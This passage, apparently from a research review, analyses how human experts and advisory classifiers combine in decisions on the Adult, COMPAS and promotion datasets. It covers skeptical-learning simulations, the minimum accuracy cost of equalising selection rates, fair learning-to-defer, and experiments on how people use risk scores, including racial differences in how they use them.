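| Accept all | 0.74 | +0.02 | 0.66 | 0.52 | −0.02 | 0.52 |
| Choose at random | 0.89 | +0.14 | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.64 |
| Reject all | 1.00 | +0.21 | 0.83 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.69 |

When this expert rejects every suggestion, the final labels are the recorded ones, so the gap of 0.21 on Adult is the gap in the census data. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) reports that 31% of men and 11% of women have the positive label in a larger version of the dataset. On COMPAS the gap is negative because men are less likely than women to have the favourable label. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) also lists men as the disadvantaged group when it divides that dataset by sex.

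Accepting everything almost eliminates the gap between men and women, but it makes about a quarter of the final labels wrong on Adult and nearly half on COMPAS. No real expert knows every answer and accepts every suggestion anyway, so these figures are a limiting case. They show how much damage deference can do when the person is better than the model, which the earlier simulations could not.

### Why the mixing formula is slightly off

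If the expert's choices did not affect the model, and the program questioned every disagreement, random acceptance with even odds would give results halfway between those of always accepting and always rejecting. For accuracy, that midpoint is 0.87 on Adult and 0.76 on COMPAS, but random acceptance reached 0.89 and 0.80 in the simulation.

The gaps fit less well, with midpoints of 0.115 on Adult and −0.08 on COMPAS against observed gaps of 0.14 and −0.15. With a fixed model, the COMPAS gap could fall outside the range from −0.14 to −0.02 only by chance. The observed gap is outside it by just 0.01, however. About 19% of the people in COMPAS are women, which would be roughly 380 in 2,000 records, so changing four women's labels would move the gap by about that much.

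The results differ mainly because the model learned from different labels in each run. When the expert accepted everything on Adult, 74% of the labels used to train the model were correct, and the model's accuracy was 0.66. When the expert accepted at random, 89% were correct and the model's accuracy was 0.76. With perfect labels, it reached 0.83. Because the model was better under random acceptance than under full acceptance, mixing its labels with the expert's gave a better result than the midpoint.

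Using the model's accuracy from the random runs brings the formula closer to the observed values. It predicts (1.00 + 0.76) / 2 = 0.88 on Adult, where the simulation gave 0.89, and (1.00 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.82 on COMPAS, where the simulation gave 0.80.

Retraining can also account for the gaps. For random acceptance to produce the observed gaps, the model would need a gap of about +0.07 on Adult and −0.16 on COMPAS, both much larger than the gaps under full acceptance. This is plausible because a model that learns from more accurate labels also learns more of the difference between men and women in the records.

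The correction is still only approximate. An expert who is always right and accepts with even odds should adopt at most half of the model's errors on average, but on COMPAS, where the model's error rate was 36%, 20% of the final labels were wrong under random acceptance. This may be because the model made more errors early in each run than its reported accuracy suggests. The doubt threshold reduces errors by leaving some disagreements to the expert, which may be why full acceptance on Adult gave a final accuracy of 0.74 when the model's own accuracy was 0.66.

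On both datasets, the model's accuracy was 17 points lower with full acceptance than with full rejection. Each time the expert accepted a wrong suggestion, it was added to the model's training data as a correct answer. An institution that retrains a model on its staff's final decisions runs the same risk, and may not notice if it measures the model only by how often staff agree with it.

### Weaker experts on the promotion data

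On HR, the model's accuracy stayed at 0.93 whatever the perfect expert did, so retraining made little difference and the midpoint is a good approximation. The last column of the table gives the midpoint for a model that always predicts "no promotion", which is right for 92% of employees.

| Expert | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with random acceptance | Midpoint with a model that always predicts "no" |
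|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Right 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Coin-Tosser | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

*A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* concludes that Frank's intervention improves decision accuracy. In ordinary skeptical learning with random acceptance, accuracy improves for the two experts who are less accurate than the model, but the perfect expert loses five points of accuracy.

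The Coin-Tosser's accuracy could improve from 0.50 to 0.70 without any knowledge of the employees. On its own, the Coin-Tosser promotes half of them. If the model always predicts "no" and the Coin-Tosser accepts half of its suggestions, 25% of employees are still promoted. They are selected at random, so only about 8% of them have a promotion in the records. Accuracy rises to 0.71 because fewer employees are promoted, even though the choice of whom to promote is no better than before.

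Retraining would not necessarily correct such a model. In this example, three quarters of the final labels are "no", and the "yes" labels are unrelated to anything in the employees' records. Nothing in these labels would lead a retrained model to start predicting "yes" for anyone.

### Comparison with a constant answer

A similar question arises for the small gaps under full acceptance, which had an accuracy of 0.74 on Adult and 0.52 on COMPAS. Giving everyone the same answer would do about as well, since "no" is right for about 75% of people in Adult and either answer is right for about half of the COMPAS sample.

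Giving everyone the same label produces no selection-rate or error-rate gaps. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* notes that it also satisfies individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get the same label, under any definition of similarity. The gaps of 0.02 may therefore come from a model that rarely distinguished between people, in which case they are weak evidence of how it treated men and women.

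Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment that Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) report in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*. They trained a neural network on Adult under two fairness constraints at once, and its accuracy fell to 75.7% overall, 69.3% for men and 88.8% for women. About 69% of the men and 89% of the women in the dataset have the negative label, so a network that predicted that label for nearly everyone would have almost exactly these accuracies.

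For Frank, this explanation is an inference, and the Adult results are some evidence against its simplest version. A model that always predicted "no" would have an accuracy of 0.75, but the model's accuracy under full acceptance was 0.66, so on average it must have wrongly predicted "yes" for at least 9% of people. Because the reported figures are averages, it could still have predicted "no" for nearly everyone in some repetitions and not in others.

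The evidence is stronger on COMPAS. When half of the labels are positive, an accuracy of 0.52 means that people with a positive label were only four percentage points more likely to receive a positive decision than people with a negative one. The decisions had little to do with the records, whether those decisions were nearly constant or nearly random. The absence of the 14-point gap is therefore not an achievement, because random decisions would also have removed it.

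Selection rates for each sex would show how close the decisions came to giving everyone the same label. The next table illustrates this with three invented sets of final labels for 400 men and 200 women. Of these, 124 men and 22 women are high earners, in line with the rates in Adult. All three sets have 74% accuracy and a selection-rate gap of 2 points, the same as full acceptance.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
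|---|---|---|---|
| Men labelled as high earners | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 108 (27%) |
| Women labelled as high earners | 16 (8%) | 16 (8%) | 50 (25%) |
| High-earning men correctly labelled | 20 of 124 (16%) | 8 of 124 (6%) | 62 of 124 (50%) |
| High-earning women correctly labelled | 3 of 22 (14%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Other men wrongly labelled as high earners | 20 of 276 (7%) | 32 of 276 (12%) | 46 of 276 (17%) |
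| Other women wrongly labelled as high earners | 13 of 178 (7%) | 1 of 178 (1%) | 38 of 178 (21%) |

Set 1 labels almost everyone "no" and misses most high earners of both sexes. Set 3 identifies about half of the high earners, so its small gap would not come from treating nearly everyone alike. Sets 1 and 2 have identical selection rates, but in set 2 a high-earning woman is more than ten times as likely as a high-earning man to be labelled correctly.

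Set 1 and set 2 could not be distinguished by selection rates alone, and the simulation reports no error-rate gaps. The published results determine these gaps only when the perfect expert rejects every suggestion. The expert then makes no errors, so both error-rate gaps are zero. On Adult, the response with the largest selection-rate gap therefore satisfies equalised odds exactly.

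## Adding fairness controls to the simulated decisions

Frank has four checks, which let it do more than question doubtful labels. The person may refuse two of the checks. The simulations in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* show how much the checks narrow the gap between men and women and how much they reduce accuracy.

### The four checks

1. **Supervisor's rules.** A supervisor can fix the label for every record with a certain feature. The person cannot refuse.
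2. **Identical records.** Two records that match on everything except the protected attribute must get the same label. The person cannot refuse this either.
3. **Objections.** The model questions a doubtful label, as in ordinary skeptical learning, and the person may keep it.
4. **Relabelling.** From time to time, the program compares the groups' selection rates and proposes new labels for some records to close the gap. The person may refuse.

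The first two apply to everyone, whether the person tends to accept suggestions or reject them. The other two depend on the person's cooperation.

With all the checks available, accuracy for the always-right expert who rejects suggestions falls from 1.00 to 0.83 on Adult, and the gap falls from 0.21 to 0.03. On COMPAS, accuracy falls from 1.00 to 0.77 and the gap goes from −0.14 to zero.

These figures imply that the simulated expert rejected every objection the model made to an individual decision, but let the program relabel decisions later for the sake of the group totals. An expert who refused both would have kept almost all of the recorded labels, and the gap would have remained. A real loan officer who rejects the model's objections might well refuse the relabelling too.

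An expert who accepts every objection leaves relabelling much less to do, since full acceptance had already almost removed both gaps without the checks.

### What each check does

The researchers also ran the simulation with one check at a time. The table gives the results for the always-right expert, with the full system in the last row.

| Checks in use | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
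|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | +0.21 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Supervisor's rule only | 0.96 | +0.23 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Identical records only | 1.00 | +0.22 | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Relabelling only | 0.84 | −0.02 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Full system (no rule on COMPAS) | 0.83 | +0.03 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

Only relabelling narrows the gap. The check on identical records changes very little, because few people in these datasets have an exact counterpart of the other sex. It also can't affect differences that arise from other features. If men in the data work longer hours and earn more, the check doesn't apply to a man and a woman whose hours differ. On COMPAS it lowered accuracy by two points, because people with identical records can have different outcomes, and even an expert who knew both outcomes would have to give them the same label.

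The COMPAS rule gave the positive label to everyone with prior offences, and it made 35% of the labels wrong without narrowing the gap. The rule is odd because "positive" in this simulation is the favourable label, no rearrest, so it predicted that people with a criminal record would not be rearrested. It may have been based on the original coding, in which "positive" means rearrest.

Reversing the rule would not necessarily have reduced its errors. The 35% are people with prior offences whose recorded label is negative. A reversed rule would instead be wrong about everyone with prior offences whose recorded label is positive, and that group is smaller only if less than 70% of the sample has a prior offence. Both versions of the rule use a single feature to overrule an expert who was right about everyone.

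The rule also can't have caused the fall in accuracy on COMPAS from 1.00 to 0.77 with the full system, because the researchers had switched it off for those runs. Relabelling accounts for nearly all of that loss. The small differences between relabelling alone and the full system may just be variation between runs.

### A less accurate expert on the promotion data

On HR, the checks raised the accuracy of the Coin-Tosser who responds at random from 0.70 to 0.82. As with this expert's earlier rise from 0.50 to 0.70, promoting fewer people could explain the whole improvement. If promotions are unrelated to the records, the 8% base rate gives

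accuracy = 0.92 − 0.84 × share promoted.

Promoting 26% of employees at random would give an accuracy of 0.70, and promoting 12% at random would give 0.82. If the Coin-Tosser instead kept promoting about 25%, an accuracy of 0.82 would mean that it promoted nearly everyone who was promoted in the records. The actual result could lie anywhere between these two cases, and only the number of people promoted would show where.

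### The least accuracy that closing a gap can cost

An expert who reproduces the recorded labels also reproduces the gap between groups in those labels, so closing the gap always reduces accuracy. The minimum reduction can be derived with a short argument.

Let d be the gap in the recorded labels, and let π be the smaller group's share of all records. Suppose the final labels give both groups the same selection rate s, while the recorded rates are r₁ in the larger group and r₂ in the smaller. Changing a group's selection rate from r to s means changing at least a share |s − r| of its labels, and each change is an error against the record. The loss of accuracy over everyone is therefore at least

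(1 − π) × |s − r₁| + π × |s − r₂|.

The two distances add up to at least d, however s is chosen. A change of one percentage point affects fewer people in the smaller group, so the cheapest method is to leave the larger group alone and change the smaller group's rate by the full amount:

least loss of accuracy = d × π.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the central inequality, that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a version that accounts for group sizes and for different costs of wrongful approvals and refusals. When the two costs are equal, this version reduces to the formula above.

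According to Zhao and Gordon, 67.3% of the people in Adult are men, so 32.7% are women. In COMPAS, about 19% are women. The next table compares the minimum loss of accuracy with the larger losses from two other ways of closing the gap completely, and with the accuracy that Frank lost.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the recorded labels | 21 points | 14 points |
| Loss if only women's labels change (the minimum) | 6.9 points | 2.7 points |
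| Loss if the overall selection rate stays the same | 9.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Loss if only men's labels change | 14.1 points | 11.3 points |
| Loss with Frank's full system | 17 points | 23 points |

Frank narrowed the gap on Adult to 3 points. The minimum loss needed to do this is 5.9 points, and Frank's actual loss was almost three times that. On COMPAS, its loss was more than eight times the minimum. The exact share of women in Frank's COMPAS sample makes little difference to this conclusion, because the smaller group can't be more than half of the total and so the minimum can't exceed 7 points.

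The method that loses the least accuracy is not always the most attractive one. On Adult, it labels an extra 21% of women as high earners without taking that label from any men. On COMPAS, women have the higher favourable rate, so this method gives an unfavourable label to 14% of women who were not rearrested. A court that instead gave more men the favourable label would make about four times as many errors, but nobody would receive a worse label than before.

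### Why Frank lost more than the minimum

On Adult, the choice of whose labels to change could explain most of the extra accuracy loss. Relabelling alone moved the gap by 23 points, from 0.21 to −0.02. Making that change entirely by switching men's positive labels to negative would lower accuracy by 15.5 points, close to the observed loss of 16. The published averages don't establish that Frank did this, because a mixture of changes to both groups, some cancelling out, could give the same totals.

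On COMPAS, many of the label changes must have cancelled each other out. Relabelling alone made 25% of the labels wrong but narrowed the gap by only 8 points. Changing men's labels, which loses more accuracy than the other direct method, would have narrowed the gap by the same amount while lowering accuracy by 6.5 points. At least 18 points of the accuracy loss from relabelling therefore did not help narrow the gap.

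One possible cause is the small number of records early in each run. After 100 COMPAS records, the program would have processed about 19 women, and chance alone would typically shift the measured gap by around 13 points. If the program corrects that gap, it changes correct labels in response to noise. If the gap later swings the other way, the program may change more labels to compensate. The opposite errors cancel out in the selection rates, but each one still lowers accuracy. An institution that relabels past decisions could avoid some of these errors by waiting until it has enough cases from the smaller group.

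All these losses are measured against the recorded labels, so some of them could be corrections of past unfairness.

### The effect on error rates

Relabelling also ended the equalised odds that the always-right expert's decisions had satisfied on both datasets.

On COMPAS, the two sexes have different base rates, so error rates could be equal and the selection-rate gap zero only if the true-positive rate equalled the false-positive rate. With half the labels positive, accuracy would then be 50%. The final labels were 77% accurate, so they must have treated men and women with the same outcome differently. If they were about equally accurate for both sexes, men were roughly 8 percentage points more likely than women with the same outcome to get the favourable label, averaged over the two outcomes.

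The same reasoning applies to Adult. If equalised odds held, the fall in the selection-rate gap from 0.21 to 0.03 would mean that the true-positive and false-positive rates were only about 14 points apart. With a base rate of 25%, accuracy could then be at most about 79%, but it was 83%, so equalised odds did not hold. Relabelling thus replaced a selection-rate gap with an error-rate gap, and an institution that reported only the selection-rate gap would present the change as entirely an improvement.

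### When narrowing the gap costs little

The minimum loss applies in full only to decisions that were perfect before the change. Labels with no gap can still be 93% accurate on Adult and 97% accurate on COMPAS. An expert who is right 85% of the time is below both limits, so the bound alone doesn't force that expert to give up any accuracy. Laufer and colleagues make this point about US discrimination law, under which a plaintiff can defeat a company's defence by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve the business equally well. They find that accuracy and equal selection rates unavoidably conflict only at accuracies that real models seldom reach, which would weaken a company's argument that the conflict is inevitable.

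They also looked for a better model by retraining a random forest on random resamples of Adult up to 100 times and keeping the version with the smallest selection-rate gap on separate data. On average, searching more versions reduced the gap on new data without reducing usefulness to the company.

Zhao and Gordon achieved a larger reduction on the same dataset. They trained a neural network to predict income and penalised it when a second network managed to infer each person's sex from its internal features. Without the penalty, the first network had an error rate of 15.7% and a gap of 18.9 points. With a moderate penalty, the error rate was 16.6% and the gap was 3.2 points. The network lost less than one point of accuracy, whereas Frank lost 17 to reach almost the same gap. A penalty ten times as large raised the error rate to 20.1% and narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points.

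The comparison favours the network, because it started with errors that could be rearranged. The always-right expert made no errors, so every label that Frank changed had been correct. Real experts do make errors, which makes them more like the network. For them, a method that carefully chooses which decisions to change may close most of a fairness gap with little loss of accuracy, while indiscriminate relabelling can still reduce accuracy substantially.

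### Suggestions with explanations

Frank can support a suggestion with real or synthetic records as examples and counterexamples. In another test, simulated experts were shown such examples before deciding whether to accept each suggestion. The naive Bayes expert accepted 94% of suggestions on the Adult dataset, compared with 52% when it responded at random.

Whether such a high acceptance rate helps depends on how often the suggestions are right. With two possible labels, each accepted suggestion either corrects an error or creates one. Suppose the program makes 100 suggestions, of which 70 are right, and the expert can't tell which. Accepting 94% would correct about 38 more labels than it spoiled, while accepting 52% would give a net gain of about 21. If only 40 were right, the same acceptance rates would give net losses of about 19 and 10. Explanations that make people accept more suggestions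 therefore increase the model's effect on accuracy, whether that effect is good or bad.

The gap between men's and women's selection rates narrows if the accepted changes raise women's rate more than men's, which can happen even when most of those changes are wrong.

Another difficulty is that, as Mazzoni and colleagues explain, Frank generates the examples from the latest version of the model and its training data, which consist of the person's own earlier decisions. The examples therefore show whether a new decision fits the old ones. A manager who has repeatedly passed over qualified women would see past cases that support passing over another. Such examples help a person stay consistent but don't protect against a settled bias. The 94% for naive Bayes is also weak evidence about how people would respond to the same examples, because naive Bayes is a formula.

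### Letting the system choose who decides

In learning to defer, unlike in skeptical learning, the model decides most cases itself and passes the rest to a person, ideally those the person is more likely than the model to get right. The person's influence then depends on which cases the model passes on, and the system's designer can control that choice directly.

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, work out how to do this under a limit on unfairness. They stress that a fair model and a fair person can make unfair decisions together. Suppose a model and an officer would each approve 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, and the system sends half of each group to the officer. If the officer approves 40 of the 50 applicants sent from group A and the model approves 40 of the other 50, 80 people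 in that group are approved. If each approves only 10 of their 50 in group B, the total there is 20. The approval rates then differ by 60 percentage points, even though the model and the officer would each have approved both groups at the same rate if deciding alone.

The system therefore has to choose the model's decisions and the deferrals together. For demographic parity, the best rule gives each case three scores and takes the option with the highest:

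refuse: probability that refusal is right

approve: probability that approval is right − t

defer: probability that the person is right − t × probability that the person would approve

The adjustment t is positive for the group with too many approvals and negative for the other. Its magnitude is larger for the smaller group because each changed decision moves that group's selection rate further, as in the minimum-loss calculation.

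In one example, an applicant has a 58% chance of repaying, and the officer has a 55% chance of judging the case correctly and a 50% chance of approving it. With no adjustment, the scores are 0.42 for refusal, 0.58 for approval and 0.55 for deferral, so the model approves the loan. With t = 0.1, the scores are 0.42, 0.48 and 0.50, so the case goes to the officer. With t = −0.1, they are 0.42, 0.68 and 0.60, so the model approves the loan. The model can therefore decide one applicant's case while the officer decides another's, even if both have the same prospects, because they belong to different groups.

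Charusaie and Samadi tested the method on two tabular datasets. For COMPAS, they had real human judgements on 1,000 cases. People had read a description of each defendant and predicted whether that person would reoffend within two years. Charusaie and Samadi limited the selection-rate gap between white and non-white defendants. Their method achieved smaller gaps than two earlier methods, but had no clear advantage in accuracy when the size of the gap didn't matter. These gaps can't be compared directly with those in Frank's COMPAS results, which are between men and women.

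The second dataset, ACSIncome, has 1.6 million rows from the American Community Survey and a yes-or-no label for income. It has no human judgements, so the researchers simulated an expert who judged 85% of white people and 60% of non-white people correctly. This time they limited violations of equalised odds. The final decisions stayed within the limits on new data and became more accurate as the limits were relaxed.

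With an expert like this, accuracy can conflict with equal error rates. Suppose a model is right about 80% of people in both groups and, like the expert, makes both kinds of error equally often. The most accurate system would send every white person's case to the expert and leave the others to the model. Error rates would then be 15% for white people and 20% for non-white people. Using the model for everyone would equalise the rates at 20%, but only by making decisions about white people worse. Sending more non-white people's cases to the expert would be worse still, since the expert is wrong about 40% of them. More human review helps a disadvantaged group only if the reviewers are good at judging that group's cases.

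Unlike Frank, deferral also requires examples of the person's decisions together with the recorded outcomes, so that the designer can estimate when the person is likely to be right. Mazzoni and colleagues propose a combined system, Bridget, that begins with skeptical learning and lets the model take over once it matches the person's decisions well enough and the person agrees. Bridget then sends uncertain cases and some random ones back to the person, to discourage overreliance. They had not yet tested it and planned to add fairness checks, which would matter because a model that takes over because it imitates the person is likely to copy the person's fairness gap too.

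The more recent *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a deferral method with no explicit fairness constraint. It notes that in lending, the pattern of deferrals could itself reveal demographic information about applicants.

Simulating experts with a fixed accuracy also leaves out how deferral affects the person. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Too Much of the Same*, using images and text instead of tabular records. On a chest X-ray dataset where about 3% of the training cases were positive, three methods that deferred about 10% of all cases sent 38% to 48% of the positive cases to a person. A reviewer would therefore see a very different mix of cases from that in the whole dataset.

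Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. People whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a more even mix, and this held for both classes. They suggest that participants expected more variety and began to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up. The choice of which cases to defer to an expert can therefore change the expert's accuracy, so a system designed for an expert who is 85% accurate for one group and 60% for another could exceed its error-rate limits in use.

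## Lay participants who receive advice on court records

The simulations show the effects of each response to advice, but not which response people choose, because the simulated experts followed fixed rules. A real person forms a view of each case and may trust a recommendation about one defendant but not a similar one about another. Researchers study this by showing the same cases to people with and without advice. In the experiments described here, members of the public read cases drawn from US court records and predicted how each defendant would behave if released. The first results date from 2019, when there was very little research of this kind.

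### A risk score and the defendant's race

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely each defendant was to be arrested or miss court before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the outcomes were on record. In the full dataset of 47,141 defendants, 29.8% were arrested or missed court before trial.

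Chance determined that 304 participants also saw a model's risk score and 250 did not. The model used age, type of offence and three facts about criminal history. The profiles contained the same facts plus race and gender, which the model ignored. Participants earned more for better predictions, according to the formula

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if not.

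Participants did better with the score than without it, but most would have done better still by copying it. The average reward was 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, while predictions from the model alone would have earned 0.807. With 50% as the cut-off for high risk, the false-positive rate was 17.7% without the score, 14.8% with it and 10.1% for the model alone. Participants also judged poorly when to rely on the score. Their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

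Among participants who received the score, the false-positive rate fell 39% of the way from the unaided participants' rate to the model's, for both Black and white defendants. A large gap remained between the two groups, with false-positive rates of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

To see whether participants responded to the score differently by race, Green and Chen calculated its influence on the predictions about each defendant:

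influence = (prediction with score − prediction without) / (score − prediction without).

Influence is the weight on the model, like q in the formula for random acceptance. When the score was lower than the unaided prediction, its influence was 0.61 for Black defendants and 0.60 for white ones. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. So participants complied selectively by race only when the score indicated a higher risk than they had predicted.

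The effect on the predictions was small. Scores above the unaided predictions exceeded them by an average of 11 percentage points. These scores raised predictions by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. Participants could adjust their predictions only in steps of 10 points, and the 1.2-point difference was not statistically significant when averaged by defendant.

Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score did in 30% of predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants. Race was not a significant predictor of these increases once Green and Chen controlled for criminal history and other characteristics. Participants tended to add risk for prior arrests and convictions, which the score already included, and Black defendants had more of both. A person can therefore widen a racial gap by counting criminal history twice, without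 responding to race.

In a follow-up published in November 2019, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the same researchers tested five ways of presenting the score on 1,156 people, including a group that did not see it. When participants saw the score together with the profile, the influence of higher scores was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a difference of 0.38. When participants made their own prediction before seeing the score, the difference was 0.07. The two differences have different baselines, because the first compares participants with other participants and the second compares them with their own first answers. But the racial difference also fell on a simpler measure, the average distance between prediction and score, from 2.3 points to 0.6.

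Predicting first also produced the most accurate predictions. Telling participants the outcome after each case made them less accurate, apparently because many began to predict near 0% or 100%. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score did not help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) has since tested a different kind of explanation, about a model's fairness, in a parole experiment.

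### How rarely advice changes a prediction

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) showed 103 people descriptions of 50 defendants from the COMPAS data, which gave sex, age, charge and criminal record but not race. Participants answered yes or no to whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, saw the prediction of a model that was right 68% of the time, and then answered again. The yes-or-no format makes it possible to count overrides.

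The participants changed only 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. They switched to the model's answer 340 times and away from it 50 times. They had initially disagreed with the model 1,458 times, so they accepted 23% of the suggestions that contradicted them. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, so about 230 changes corrected an error and about 160 introduced one.

When participants change so few answers, advice can't change the gap between two groups much. If 7.6% of answers change in each group, neither group's selection rate can move by more than 7.6 percentage points. The gap can move by at most 15.2 points, and only if every change is favourable in one group and unfavourable in the other. In practice, most changes cancelled out. Participants switched 260 answers to "won't reoffend" and 130 to "will reoffend", so the share of defendants they expected to reoffend fell by 2.5 points, from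 48.3% to 45.8%.

The formula for random acceptance gives a more realistic estimate. Suppose people deciding alone have a selection-rate gap of 20 points and the model has none. If they accept 23% of contrary suggestions in both groups, the gap falls only to about 15 points, so an institution that buys a fairer model would keep about three quarters of its old gap.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that advice to expect no reoffending changed more answers than advice to expect it. They had predicted this from the presumption of innocence, but their counts suggest the simpler explanation that participants disagreed with more lenient suggestions than severe ones, and so had more of them to accept. Participants predicted reoffending more often than the model did, and in 1,149 of the 1,458 disagreements only the participant expected the defendant to reoffend. They accepted 22% of these lenient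 suggestions (253 of 1,149) and 28% of the severe ones they disagreed with (87 of 309).

Further tests with 20 people per condition found that paying people to follow the advice had an effect, but found no clear effect from revealing the outcomes or paying for accuracy. With so few participants, the tests could easily have missed a modest effect.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, one on rearrest and the others mostly on medical images, reviews and misinformation. When people disagreed with the advice, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates imply that people accepted about 29% of contrary advice and changed about 10% of all decisions, which is close to the 2019 figures.

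Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and the model disagree, a second person who has not seen the advice should decide between them. In simulated pairings, this was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving the first person advice. The second person chose the model's answer 71% of the time when it was correct, but the model's wrong answers were also chosen more often. The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The reanalysis does not compare demographic groups.

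### A learned rule for when to advise

If people often ignore good advice and sometimes follow bad advice, a designer can try to show advice only when it is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, saw room for this approach in the data from the follow-up experiment. Among people who predicted before seeing the score, the first answer was already at least as accurate as the score in 66% of cases.

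Their rule takes three inputs: the defendant's profile without race or gender, the model's risk score and the participant's first prediction. To train it, they used the 6,250 predictions that people had made without a score in the 2019 experiment. They labelled each one "advise" if the model had been closer to the outcome than the person, and "don't advise" otherwise. A third of the labels were "advise". A random forest then learned to predict the label from the three inputs.

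To give the forest more examples, they added copies of the defendants with slightly different ages and simulated more human predictions, which brought the total to 81,058 examples. They then set the forest's threshold so that it would give advice in a third of the training cases. The outcome is not available when the rule is in use, so the rule relies on which combinations of case, score and human answer tended to have the model closer to the truth than the human in the training data.

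They tested the rule on 1,096 new participants, who each assessed 50 defendants from a pool of 300. Everyone made a first prediction alone. What happened next depended on the condition:

- **No advice:** the first prediction was final.
- **Always shown:** the participant saw the score every time and could revise the prediction.
- **Shown at random:** chance determined when the score appeared.
- **Learned rule:** the score appeared when the forest predicted that it would help.
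- **Perfect timing:** the score appeared exactly when it was more accurate than the first prediction. This requires knowing the outcome, so it is a benchmark and not a usable method.

In 74% of cases, the learned rule correctly decided whether to give advice. In the condition where participants always received advice, giving it was the right choice in only 42% of cases, because participants' first predictions were often at least as good as the score.

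### Accuracy and racial gaps in the five conditions

The score in the table is the average reward under the same formula as before. Predictions above 30% count as high risk, which is the positive label here. The high-risk shares follow from the error rates and the percentage of defendants in the pool who violated their release terms (32%).

| | No advice | Always shown | Shown at random | Learned rule | Perfect timing |
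|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions with advice | 0% | 100% | 25% | 37% | 39% |
| Score | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.825 |
| Defendants rated high-risk | 56% | 45% | 45% | 31% | 33% |
| False-positive rate | 53% | 38% | 39% | 23% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 36% | 42% | 44% | 51% | 38% |
| Racial disparity | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.102 | 0.145 | 0.138 |

The learned rule gave better predictions than constant advice, and the model alone scored only slightly higher, at about 0.80. Participants became more lenient, rating 31% of defendants high-risk instead of 45%, which lowered false positives and raised false negatives. They also became better at distinguishing defendants who would violate their release terms from those who would comply. With the learned rule, violators were 26 percentage points more likely to be rated high-risk, compared with 20 points with constant advice and 11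 without any advice.

The error rates are more informative here than the score, because answering 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, as much as participants achieved with the learned rule. Noti and Chen also report one minus the average error. On that measure, participants with the learned rule scored 0.622 and the model scored 0.603. This is weak evidence that the participants predicted better than the model, since answering 0% for everyone would have scored about 0.68.

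The last row of the table combines the two error-rate gaps:

disparity = share who comply × (Black − white false-positive rate) + share who violate × (white − Black false-negative rate).

A positive value means that participants were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same outcome. They were harsher in every condition, but least so with no advice or with advice at random times. The model had the highest disparity, even though it did not use race. Unaided participants may have had a low disparity partly because their predictions, much like coin flips, had little relation to the outcome.

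Noti and Chen conclude that the learned rule beats constant advice on both accuracy and fairness. It does on their combined measure, but only by 0.145 to 0.152, and the separate rates support the conclusion less clearly.

| | Always shown: Black | Always shown: white | Learned rule: Black | Learned rule: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 45.6% | 29.7% | 31.9% | 13.2% |
| False-negative rate | 38.6% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 54.8% |
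| Rated high-risk | 52% | 34% | 39% | 20% |

With the learned rule, defendants of both races who would comply with their release terms were much less likely to get a high-risk rating. The improvement was larger for white defendants, so the false-positive gap grew from 15.9 to 18.7 points, though this change was not statistically significant. The false-negative gap shrank from 12.7 to 5.0 points, a statistically significant change. It shrank mainly because participants missed more Black defendants who went on to violate their release terms. The selection-rate gap hardly changed, at 18 points with constant advice and 19 with the learned rule.

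The experiment also replicated part of the 2019 finding about race. With constant advice, a score higher than the participant's first answer had an influence of 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants. This difference disappeared with the learned rule. The other part of the 2019 finding, that participants went above the score for Black defendants and below it for white defendants, did not recur in any condition.

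### Random timing and random acceptance

This experiment randomised whether participants saw the score, not whether they accepted it. Those who saw it chose what to do with it, and could still follow it more often for some defendants than for others.

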